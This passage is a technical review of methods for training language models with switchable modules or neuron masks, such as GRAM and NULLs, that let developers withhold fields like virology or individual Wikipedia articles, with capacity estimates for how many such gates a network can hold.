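To test more gates, Roland and colleagues trained models with 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 gated topics. The gated topics always made up 20% of the training text, so each topic's share fell from 5% with four topics to 1% with twenty. The ratio on general topics stayed at about 0.88, and topics with open gates scored between 0.89 and 0.91. Closed topics scored between 0.65 and 0.74, rising modestly with the number of topics. They expected this rise because each module had less text to learn its topic from. The experiment doesn't show whether adding gates would cause any rise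 without this reduction in text.

The separation still held at twenty topics, so the sweep does not establish a maximum. It also does not show that a fixed set of weights can hold twenty topics as well as it holds four, because each new topic came with a new module. The published scores are averages over topics, so they could hide a topic that leaked badly.

### Four technical fields

The next model had 800 million parameters and was trained on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. It was also trained on about 40 million tokens from each of four fields: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which represented a company's private code. The general data included scientific papers in the same format as the specialised ones. Without them, a module could have scored well just by learning how papers are laid out.

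GRAM again came close to matching five separately filtered models, using about a fifth of their training compute. Virology reached a ratio of about 0.98 with its gate open. Roland and colleagues also opened gates partway by multiplying a module's output by a number between 0 and 1. As the number increased, performance in the module's field rose smoothly and performance on general text did not change. In the example sentences they examined, closing a gate mainly made specialised words harder to predict, such as "fission" and "scission" in a sentence about nuclear physics, and left ordinary words almost as predictable as before.

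Removed fields were about as hard to restore by retraining under GRAM as under filtering. Unlearning with MaxEnt, which changes an already trained model, was much easier to reverse.

Closing gates works less well if the developer's labels are incomplete, but this affected GRAM less than filtering or LoRA. Roland and colleagues tested this by hiding half of the labels in a model with 400 million parameters. Filtering and LoRA treated unlabelled text as general, so the shared weights learned from unlabelled virology papers, and the ratio for closed fields was 0.85 with both methods. GRAM trained on the unlabelled text with every module on, and its ratio was 0.60. On general text, GRAM's ratio was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99. Roland and colleagues attribute the result to absorption, although they have not tested this directly.

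### Larger models with the same four gates

Roland and colleagues repeated the technical test at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They used more training text for larger models and kept the combined text from the four fields at 1% of the general data. At each size they compared GRAM with a filtered model trained on virology but not the other three fields. GRAM's results were close to the filtered model's, and for both methods the ratio on the missing fields fell as the models grew.

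Part of that fall comes from the baseline. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small baseline improves on cybersecurity papers mostly by learning general English, which a filtered model learns just as well. A large baseline also learns cybersecurity itself, so a model without the field falls further behind. Roland and colleagues add in their summary for a general audience that larger models are still better at the removed fields in absolute terms. If a developer needs a model's knowledge of virology to stay below a fixed level, closing the gate could therefore be enough for a small model but not for a large one.

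The result for 5 billion parameters needs some care because performance on virology with the gate open was unexpectedly high. Roland and colleagues trace this to a change in how they combined gradients from the smaller batches that make up each large training batch. In the smaller models, gradients from general text diluted the updates to the modules, and the researchers compensated by training GRAM on the special fields three or four times as often. At 5 billion parameters, they fixed the dilution but kept the extra repetitions. A check at 200 million parameters supports this account, since the fix raised the ratio for open gates from 0.75 to 1.11 and left the ratio for closed ones at about 0.7. The two largest models also had only one training run each.

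Every model in this series had four modules, so the series tests how well a larger model separates four fields but not whether it could separate more.

### Opening all the gates at once

GRAM's four gates have 16 possible settings. The main comparison used five of them, with either every gate closed or only one open. Roland and colleagues also opened all four gates together, a combination that never occurred in training with full labels. With all four open, GRAM performed as well on virology as it did with only the virology gate open.

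LoRA adapters did not combine as well as GRAM modules. Roland and colleagues trained a base model on general text only, froze it, and trained one adapter for each field, each with as many parameters as a GRAM module. Used one at a time, the adapters performed about as well as the modules. Adding all four to the base model lowered performance in every field and on general text, much as merging fine-tuned models often harms their separate skills.

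Roland and colleagues say they have no clear account of why GRAM modules combine better than the adapters. The adapters' form is probably not the reason. In models with 100 million parameters, the researchers built GRAM modules as LoRA adapters and the adapters as small MLPs, and the results depended on how the modules were trained and hardly at all on their form. Training on general text is not an obvious explanation either, since the adapters also trained partly on it.

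The ten remaining settings have two or three gates open. They include the setting a developer might want most often, with one dangerous field off and everything else on. These settings probably work too, given the good result with all four gates open, but the published comparisons do not cover them.

### Memorization sinks

A module for every subject becomes impractical if the items to remove are single documents. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, looked for a way to isolate what a model memorises from one text without giving each text its own neurons. They first let repeated texts change only the neurons reserved for memorisation. The general neurons learned more slowly because the repeated texts did not update them, and deleting the reserved neurons still damaged the model.

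The damage occurred because the general neurons were trained with the reserved neurons active and came to depend on their output. GRAM can fail in the same way. When Roland and colleagues switched on a random module for every batch of general text, closing all the gates cut the ratio on general text to 0.79. When a module was on for roughly half of the batches, the ratio was about 0.93 whether a gate was open or not. Selective gradient masking avoids the problem by keeping the reserved weights off during training on other subjects. The failure that Ghosal and colleagues found therefore does not rule out separating weights by subject, but the shared core needs training with the modules off.

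Their own solution lets every text change the shared neurons. In each MLP, 70% of the neurons are shared and always on, and the rest form a pool of *memorization sinks*. Each text has an identifier that switches on the same selection from the pool every time the text appears. The pool has far fewer neurons than there are texts, so the selections overlap.

This works because other texts overwrite a story's sinks less than they overwrite the shared neurons. When a model sees a repeated story, all the active neurons begin to memorise it. The shared neurons are active on every text, so training on other texts overwrites what they learned about the story. The story's own sinks are off most of the time and keep more of what they learned. Once the sinks predict the story well, the model's error on it is small, and the shared neurons have little left to learn from it. General patterns survive in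 the shared neurons because many texts reinforce them.

Ghosal and colleagues tested the method on 100 stories that each appeared 128 times in training. An ordinary model learned to predict them almost perfectly. Removing the sinks from a model trained with the method raised its loss to about two-thirds that of a model that had not memorised the stories, so some memorisation remained in the shared neurons. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap between memorised and unseen text. Switching on 30% of the sink pool for each text worked best. At 70%, isolation failed, probably because the sinks were on so often that they were overwritten.

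### Six million articles

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, turned these sinks into switches for individual sources. A *source* is any set of documents that someone might later want to remove together. The earlier method did not record which source had used which sinks. In the new models, called NULLs, a random-number generator selects each source's sinks based on the source's name. Anyone running the model can regenerate the selection from the name, so it doesn't need to be stored, as a supermask does.

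The largest experiment trained a model with 1 billion parameters on seven passes through all of Wikipedia, treating each of about six million articles as a source. Each MLP had 500 shared neurons and a separate pool of 8,000, of which 100 were on for any one article.

To find out what the model knew, Ghosal and colleagues turned sentences from the articles into fill-in-the-blank questions. Each question came with the correct answer and several plausible wrong ones. Their *truth ratio* is

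P(correct answer) / average P(wrong answer),

with each probability adjusted for the length of the answer. The model counts as knowing a fact if the ratio is above 1. They tested each fact with the article's own sinks on, and again with the sinks of the most similar other article in their place. They also compared the results with a model retrained without the article.

| Kind of fact | Retrained model | Effect of withholding the article's sinks |
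|---|---|---|
| Unique: in one article, and not predictable from the rest | Does not know it | Truth ratio falls sharply |
| Inferred: in one article, but predictable from the rest | Knows it | Little change |
| Shared: in several articles | Knows it | Little change |

The retrained model defines the difference between unique and inferred facts, so its results for those two kinds are true by construction. NULLs behaved the same way without retraining, which is the informative result. By contrast, two methods that unlearn an article by changing a finished model lost shared facts about as quickly as facts from the target article. NULLs also caused no measurable loss of general ability. On four standard tests, the model averaged 56.0%, and an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters averaged 55.5%.

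Ghosal and colleagues varied the number of sinks on a quarter of Wikipedia. When they shrank the pool but kept the number of sinks per article constant, the selections overlapped more, the model recalled fewer facts with the right sinks on, and slightly more of each article leaked into the shared neurons. When they instead gave each article more sinks and enlarged the pool to keep the overlap constant, the average truth ratio rose from about 1 with 50 sinks to about 5.8 with 250. The truth ratio with the sinks withheld did not change consistently. Having too few sinks therefore mainly limited how much the model remembered and had little effect on whether it could forget.

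The tests covered only a small sample of the six million switches. The main comparison used 200 randomly chosen facts of each kind. Each article had its own selection of sinks during training, but nobody has checked that every selection isolates its article.

Withholding an article's sinks also leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who has the weights and can run the generator could switch the article back on. Ghosal and colleagues mention that a developer could permanently erase an article by setting its sinks to zero, but they tested only withholding. Erasing one article would also affect others, because each neuron in the pool serves about 75,000 articles.

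The model compares a prompt with all the sources and turns on only the sinks of the closest match. A question that needs facts from two articles is therefore answered with the sinks of only one, and Ghosal and colleagues leave such questions to later work. GRAM has far fewer switches, but it can turn on several at once.

### Modules without labels

All these methods need someone to decide what the modules are for. *EMO* (2026), a mixture-of-experts language model from the Allen Institute for AI, develops groups of specialised neurons without subject labels. It has 14 billion parameters. Each mixture-of-experts layer has 128 experts, and a small network called the router picks eight of them for each token.

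In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, the router tends to send prepositions to one set of experts and proper names to another, so a single page of text uses experts from all over the network. EMO restricts all the tokens in a document to a shared pool of experts, which the router selects by averaging its scores for each expert over the whole document. Since a document usually has one subject, experts that are often used together come to specialise in the same subjects. Ai2 found groups of experts for subjects including health, film and music, and US politics.

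To prepare EMO for a task, Ai2 ranked the experts by how often the router used them on a few examples and kept only the most used. Average performance fell by about one percentage point with 32 of the 128 experts left, and by about three with 16. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on the same text did little better than guessing with the smallest sets of experts.

*EMO* (2026) tests selective use of a model's experts, which does not show that a capability can be removed. Ai2 kept the experts chosen for a task and tested the model on that task. It did not report deleting the health experts and then measuring how much the model still knew about health, or whether it had become worse at politics. Some of the 16 experts chosen for one subject may also be chosen for another. The paper presents expert subsets mainly as a way to run a model with less memory, and overlap does no harm for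 that purpose.

### Articles, topics and skills

The switches in these experiments control very different amounts of knowledge.

| Experiment | What one switch controls | Switches in one model | What the tests switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing | Forest stories, or words about virology | 1 | That subject |
| Selective gradient masking | Spanish, or biology | 1 | That subject |
| GRAM, technical text | A field | 4 | All four, or all but one |
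| GRAM, stories | A story topic | Up to 20 | Results averaged over topics |
| NULLs, Wikipedia | An article | About 6 million | A sample of articles |
| NULLs, web text | A cluster of similar pages, or the Harry Potter books | 5,001 | The Harry Potter books |
| EMO | No fixed subject | None set in advance | Experts a task did not need |

The six million articles shouldn't be counted as six million capabilities, because most contribute a few facts that appear nowhere else, and knowing those facts does not enable the model to perform a different type of task. Withholding all the articles in a field would probably not remove the field either. Thousands of articles touch on virology, for example, and NULLs use shared neurons, which no switch controls, to store whatever several articles have in common. The basics of virology would therefore stay in the model even with every virology article switched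 off.

A developer could instead define the whole field as one source. Ghosal and colleagues did something similar when they grouped web pages into 5,000 clusters by subject and added the seven Harry Potter books as another source. When they withheld the books' sinks, the model predicted the text of the books no better than a model that had never trained on them, and it continued the opening sentence of the series with a report about a city council. The test succeeded for this one large source, but they did not test the switches for the other 5,000 clusters.

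GRAM's four fields come closer to being capabilities, but Roland and colleagues measured only how well the model predicts text in each field. They did not test whether it could solve problems in virology or write working Lisp programs. They also do not know whether the separation would remain after the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used the method in its production models.

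Of these items, Spanish and Lisp are the closest to skills, since using a language takes more than knowing facts. Both are easy to label because they occur in separate texts. But arithmetic, planning and summarising occur in texts on every subject, and GRAM and NULLs both tend to put what all texts share into the part of the network that stays on.

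## Do capacity bounds limit the number of gates?

A network of fixed size can store a limited number of bits and run a limited number of circuits, so there seems to be a maximum number of capabilities that gates can control. Neither Roland and colleagues nor Ghosal and colleagues calculate this maximum. The estimates below are new calculations from the sizes of their models and published capacity figures, and no experiment has tested them.

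### Separate modules

In GRAM's model with 800 million parameters, each module has 49.2 million. A thousand modules of that size would have 49.2 billion, about 60 times as many as the original model. Ghosal and colleagues object to giving each source its own neurons because the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of sources, and a training set can have millions of sources.

A capacity bound does not limit the number of modules, because each module adds its own weights. As long as few gates are open, adding modules mostly increases storage. A closed module does no computation, so a model with one open gate uses about 850 million parameters per token, regardless of how many other modules exist. At 16 bits per parameter, a thousand modules take up 98 GB.

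The modules may also be larger than necessary. Each technical field had about 40 million tokens of text, so its module had 1.2 parameters per token, compared with about 0.05 for the baseline model. When Roland and colleagues hid half of the labels, they used much smaller modules. Each was 1.25% as wide as the baseline's MLP, and the core was 95% as wide. Together, the core and the four modules were exactly as wide as the baseline's MLP, so this model added no neurons. If the core took up half of the width, 40 such modules would fit in the other half. But the published results cover only the setting with every gate closed, so they don't show how well modules this small can store knowledge of a field.

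Testing becomes a problem sooner than storage. A thousand gates have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) possible settings. Even if gates affected one another only in pairs, there would be 499,500 pairs to test. GRAM's good result with all four gates open is little evidence about larger numbers of gates, because the outputs of open modules add up. If each module adds an unrelated disturbance of the same size, the total is twice that of one module when four are open, and 32 times when a thousand are. A developer who wanted to withhold one dangerous field and allow all the others would have to open 999 modules, which together would have 100 times as many neurons as the core.

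Training would have to change too. A thousand fields with 40 million tokens each would supply 40 billion tokens, 2.5 times as much as the general text. GRAM also switches on a random module in a fifth of the training steps on general text. In the model with 800 million parameters, each of the four modules is active in about 1,100 of these steps, but if there were a thousand modules, each would be active in four or five.

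### Overlapping masks

NULLs avoid this growth by giving each article its own subset of a shared pool of neurons. There are about 10²³² ways to choose 100 neurons out of 8,000, so the number of masks is effectively unlimited. But a mask only determines where the network stores information, and the number of parameters still limits how much it can store. At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters holds 2 to 3.6 billion bits. Even if each source had only one bit of its own, the model could hold at most 3.6 billion sources.

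With six million articles, each gets 167 parameters, which can store about 330 to 600 bits. An attribute in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies contains about 8 bits on average, so each article has room for 40 to 75 such facts. The average article is about 760 tokens long, so this is less than one bit per token. The capacity left for each article must be smaller in practice, because the same parameters also store English and the facts that many articles share. Training passed over Wikipedia only seven times, and the biography models stored just 1 bit per parameter even after 100 exposures.

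The capacity bound therefore limits the product of the number of gates and the private information behind each gate. The next table divides 2 billion bits among capabilities of different sizes, with no bits reserved for a shared core.

| What one gate controls | Private bits | Gates in a model with a billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One biographical attribute | 8 | 250 million |
| One article, at the average share | 333 | 6 million |
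| One technical field, if it fills a GRAM module | 98 million | 20 |

Overlap between the masks seems to reduce storage capacity only slightly. Two masks share 1.25 neurons on average, and each of the six million masks shares about ten with its closest match. If no two masks could share more than one neuron, there could be at most 6,463 masks. The hand-built packing of circuits follows that rule within each group of neurons. Many pairs of masks in NULLs break it, yet Ghosal and colleagues report that NULLs scored about as well as an ordinary transformer of the same size on facts found in only one article.

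This works because only one article's mask is on at a time. Other articles can then interfere only through training, when about 75,000 of them update each neuron. With many masks on together, the gates would stop being independent:

| Number of masks | Share of the pool they cover | Neurons they cover in another article's mask, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25% | 1.25 |
| 10 | 12% | 12 |
| 55 | 50% | 50 |
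| 100 | 72% | 72 |
| 366 | 99% | 99 |

If an operator opened 55 articles, half of the neurons of any closed article would also be active. With 366 open, nearly all of them would be. Six million masks therefore give six million settings when used one at a time, but not the 2^6,000,000 settings that six million separate modules would give.

### Permanent deletion

The same table describes what happens if a developer erases articles instead of withholding them. Setting one article's 100 neurons to zero removes 1.25% of the pool. After m random deletions, the share of the pool that remains is

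(1 − 100/8,000)ᵐ,

which falls to one half after about 55 deletions. The damage spreads quickly even before that. After ten deletions, only about 20 of the six million articles would still have all 100 of their neurons.

Losing a few neurons might do little harm, but nobody has measured this, since Ghosal and colleagues ran all their tests with the weights intact. Two of the tests attacked a model trained on the Harry Potter books. In one, they searched automatically for prompts that would make the model reproduce the books while the books' sinks were withheld. In the other, they fine-tuned the model on part of the books. The model resisted both attacks about as well as one that had never seen the books. These results support reversible switching, but they don't show how repeated deletion affects other articles.

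After about 55 deletions, the model might start to lose facts about the surviving articles, which would have an average of 50 neurons each. In models trained on a quarter of Wikipedia, giving each article only 50 sink neurons produced an average truth ratio of about 1, the cutoff for knowing a fact. The comparison is loose, because a network trained with 50 neurons per article could adapt to having so few.

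A larger pool would allow more deletions. For half of the pool to remain after a thousand deletions, it would need to start with about 144,000 neurons, 18 times as many as now. The pool would then grow in proportion to the number of deletions, much as GRAM grows with the number of modules. Separate modules don't need this reserve, because erasing one leaves the others unchanged.

This matters only if the company publishes the weights. A company that runs the model on its own computers can keep a list of withheld articles and never erase anything. A company that publishes the weights has to erase the articles, since users could otherwise turn them back on. Deleting 5,000 virology articles one by one would erase the entire pool, so the company would have to combine them into a single source before training.

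### Can gates remove the noise?

Outside gates might seem to avoid the limit on circuits in superposition. These circuits interfere with one another because the weights of inactive circuits stay in the network and carry noise back to the active ones. In the earlier example of 384 circuits in layers of 1,024 neurons, one active circuit uses 32 neurons, and a gate could silence the other 992.

Silencing the neurons that serve only inactive circuits would not remove the propagation error, because the formula for that error already assumes that those neurons output zero. The remaining noise passes through the 32 neurons that stay on. In any layer, about 48 other circuits share neurons with the active one, and about six of those also share neurons with it in the next layer. Each of the six reads a quarter of the active circuit's value, applies its own weights, and writes the result onto one of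 the four copies that the active circuit averages, which adds an error of about 1/16. Six unrelated errors of that size add up to √6/16, or 0.15, which is the formula's figure for layer 2.

The gate could still make the network more reliable. In the test with rotations, noise switched on neurons that should have stayed off, and the errors grew far larger than predicted. A gate that held those neurons at zero would prevent this growth.

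Removing the error itself requires control over individual connections. Each neuron in the active circuit has four copies, so each pair of neurons has 16 connections between its copies. With 384 circuits, about 11 of the 16 carry no other circuit's weights. A gate with a list of these connections could strengthen them and switch off the other five. With 1,024 circuits, only about six of the 16 would be free of other circuits' weights, so this method also eventually fails as the network fills up.

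Gibson's error-free packing avoids the problem because the connections between any two blocks belong to a single circuit, so silencing the other blocks is enough. GRAM's modules share no neurons or weights, so a closed module cannot carry noise. NULLs are only partly protected, because switching off the other 7,900 neurons in the pool does not undo the changes that other articles have made to the remaining 100.

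### The information a gate needs

A gate that reduces noise has to select the right parts of the network for each input. Naming one article out of six million takes only 22.5 bits, but the right article still has to be identified. NULLs compare the prompt with every source, which can fail for a question that falls between two sources. In a deep network, the early layers may have to finish before the circuits needed in later layers can be determined.

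Access control sets gates by user rather than by question. If a developer lets a virology laboratory use the virology module, the module's gate stays open for all of the laboratory's questions, including those about cooking. Gates set by permission therefore leave many unneeded capabilities switched on and do not provide the sparsity that makes large numbers of circuits possible.

A gate can improve an associative memory when it has the right information. In *Context-modular memory networks support high-capacity, flexible, and robust associative memories*, Podlaski, Agnes and Vogels let each context switch off particular neurons and connections. Only the parts that stay on store a memory, so memories from other contexts interfere less.

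The noise calculation for the Hopfield network gives a rough idea of the gain. Suppose 1,000 neurons serve 100 contexts, each of which uses 100 random neurons, and P patterns are spread evenly over the contexts. The noise at a neuron then has a variance of about

(P/100 + P × 0.1²)/100 = P/5,000.

The first term comes from patterns in the same context and the second from patterns in other contexts. Without contexts, the variance would be P/1,000 and the network could hold 138 patterns. With them, it can hold about five times as many, or 690. But each pattern covers 100 neurons instead of 1,000, so the total information falls from 138,000 bits to 69,000, and only about seven patterns are available in any one context. *High Capacity and Dynamic Accessibility in Associative Memory Networks* (2025), a later article by the same researchers, describes a trade-off between capacity and accessibility.

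Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval*, prove how a gate helps a network choose among N stored memories. Each memory receives a score equal to its similarity to the query plus λ times the activity of its gate, where λ sets the gate's influence. The network retrieves the correct memory with a probability of at least 1 − ε if the correct score exceeds every other by

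(1/β) ln[(1 − ε)(N − 1)/ε],

where β sets how strongly the network favours the highest score. For 99% reliability, the required gap is 11.5/β with a thousand memories and 20.2/β with six million. Multiplying the number of memories by 6,000 therefore less than doubles the gap. The gate can supply part of the gap if it favours the correct memory, but it makes retrieval harder if it favours a wrong one. In simulations by Choraria and colleagues, a stronger gate let the network tolerate noisier queries, though not extremely noisy ones. Their design also has one gate neuron per memory and a stored copy of every memory, so its size grows in proportion to N.

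A gate can also work without outside information. *Neuromodulation-inspired gated associative memory networks* (Goto, Lopez Rios and colleagues, 2025) uses a gate that responds to the network's own activity, and reports recall far beyond the Hopfield limit with unchanged weights. This means the Hopfield limit depends partly on how the network uses its weights. But no operator sets such a gate, so a developer could not use it to withhold a memory from a particular user.

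### Knowledge in the shared core

Shared knowledge probably limits the number of useful gates long before capacity does. A gate can remove only what the network learned in that gate's module or mask, so the network keeps what the core learned from other text and whatever it can infer from that. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible by any method when the capability to remove overlaps heavily with capabilities to keep. For example, knowledge of how to make vaccines overlaps with knowledge of how to make biological weapons.

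On the children's stories, filtered models and GRAM with closed gates both kept a compute ratio of nearly 0.8 on the missing topics. Roland and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for 75 steps on 128 sequences from the missing topic. The filtered models rose to 0.87 and GRAM to 0.86, about halfway back to their scores with the topic included. This recovery doesn't show a fault in GRAM's gates, since the filtered models recovered just as far and a model that already understands stories learns a new topic quickly.

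Dividing a subject more finely makes this worse. Suppose a developer replaces one gate for cybersecurity with ten, for passwords, network protocols and so on. If the core learns from some of the text in every part, closing the gate for passwords doesn't remove what the core learned about passwords from the other nine parts. Each gate therefore removes less than the original gate did. NULLs, which have a switch for every article, likewise keep anything that several articles support.

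A model might also reconstruct missing knowledge while it is running. In the discussion under a summary of GRAM by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, a commenter asked whether the method would still help once models could learn continually and derive what they lacked. The reply was that data filtering has the same problem, and that missing knowledge is still an obstacle because a user might have to supply millions of tokens of virology text, which the developer of a closed model could monitor.

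### Labels

Gates also need labels, which a developer has to choose before training. Wikipedia's article titles provided six million ready-made labels, but few other collections are already divided into the units that someone will later want to remove. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that copyright claims might require one source per publisher or author, and privacy requests one per document. Their method assigns each document to exactly one source, so a single model cannot support both divisions of the same text. They leave open how to choose the sources and how to handle a request that doesn't match any of them.

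When a field is small, its unlabelled text can outweigh its labelled text. The training data for GRAM's 800-million-parameter model contained 400 times as much general text as labelled virology. If just one token in 400 of that general text were unlabelled virology, half of the virology would be unlabelled. Absorption can draw some of this knowledge into the module, but only if the developer marks the text as unlabelled instead of general. Each added gate increases the labelling work, because labellers must distinguish its field from all the others.

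Some capabilities are learned from the same texts, so giving each text one label cannot separate them. For example, a page about vaccine trials may teach virology, statistics and how to write a report. More weights would not help, because the problem is in the training data.

### Skills too large for a small module

The argument that shared knowledge is the main limit is based on gates that each control a small amount of text. Each of GRAM's technical fields accounted for 0.25% of the training tokens, and a single article accounts for far less. But a broad skill might need so many parameters of its own that only a few modules could fit in the network.

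Suppose a skill draws on a tenth of the text in GRAM's technical test, or about 1.6 billion tokens. If its module needed as many parameters per token as the virology module had, it would need about 2 billion parameters, 2.5 times as many as the whole baseline. If it needed only as many per token as the baseline, it would need 80 million. Ten such modules would need a total of 20 billion parameters at the first ratio or 800 million at the second. The estimates are far apart because nobody has measured how small a module can be and still hold its capability.

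Roland and colleagues similarly note that their small fields and single pass over the data favour LoRA adapters, which might fall behind with longer training. They also expect that their methods could diverge from filtering if the gated fields made up more of the text. Both remarks imply that module size could become a limit for larger capabilities, though neither is supported by a measurement.

The test with Spanish stories suggests that a broad skill need not take a large share of a network. Shilov and colleagues reserved about 3% of the attention heads and MLP neurons for Spanish, and removing them took away much of the model's Spanish. But the shared weights already handled stories in English, so the reserved part did not have to learn how stories work. A module can stay small when the shared weights do most of the task, but closing its gate then leaves their part of the skill in place.
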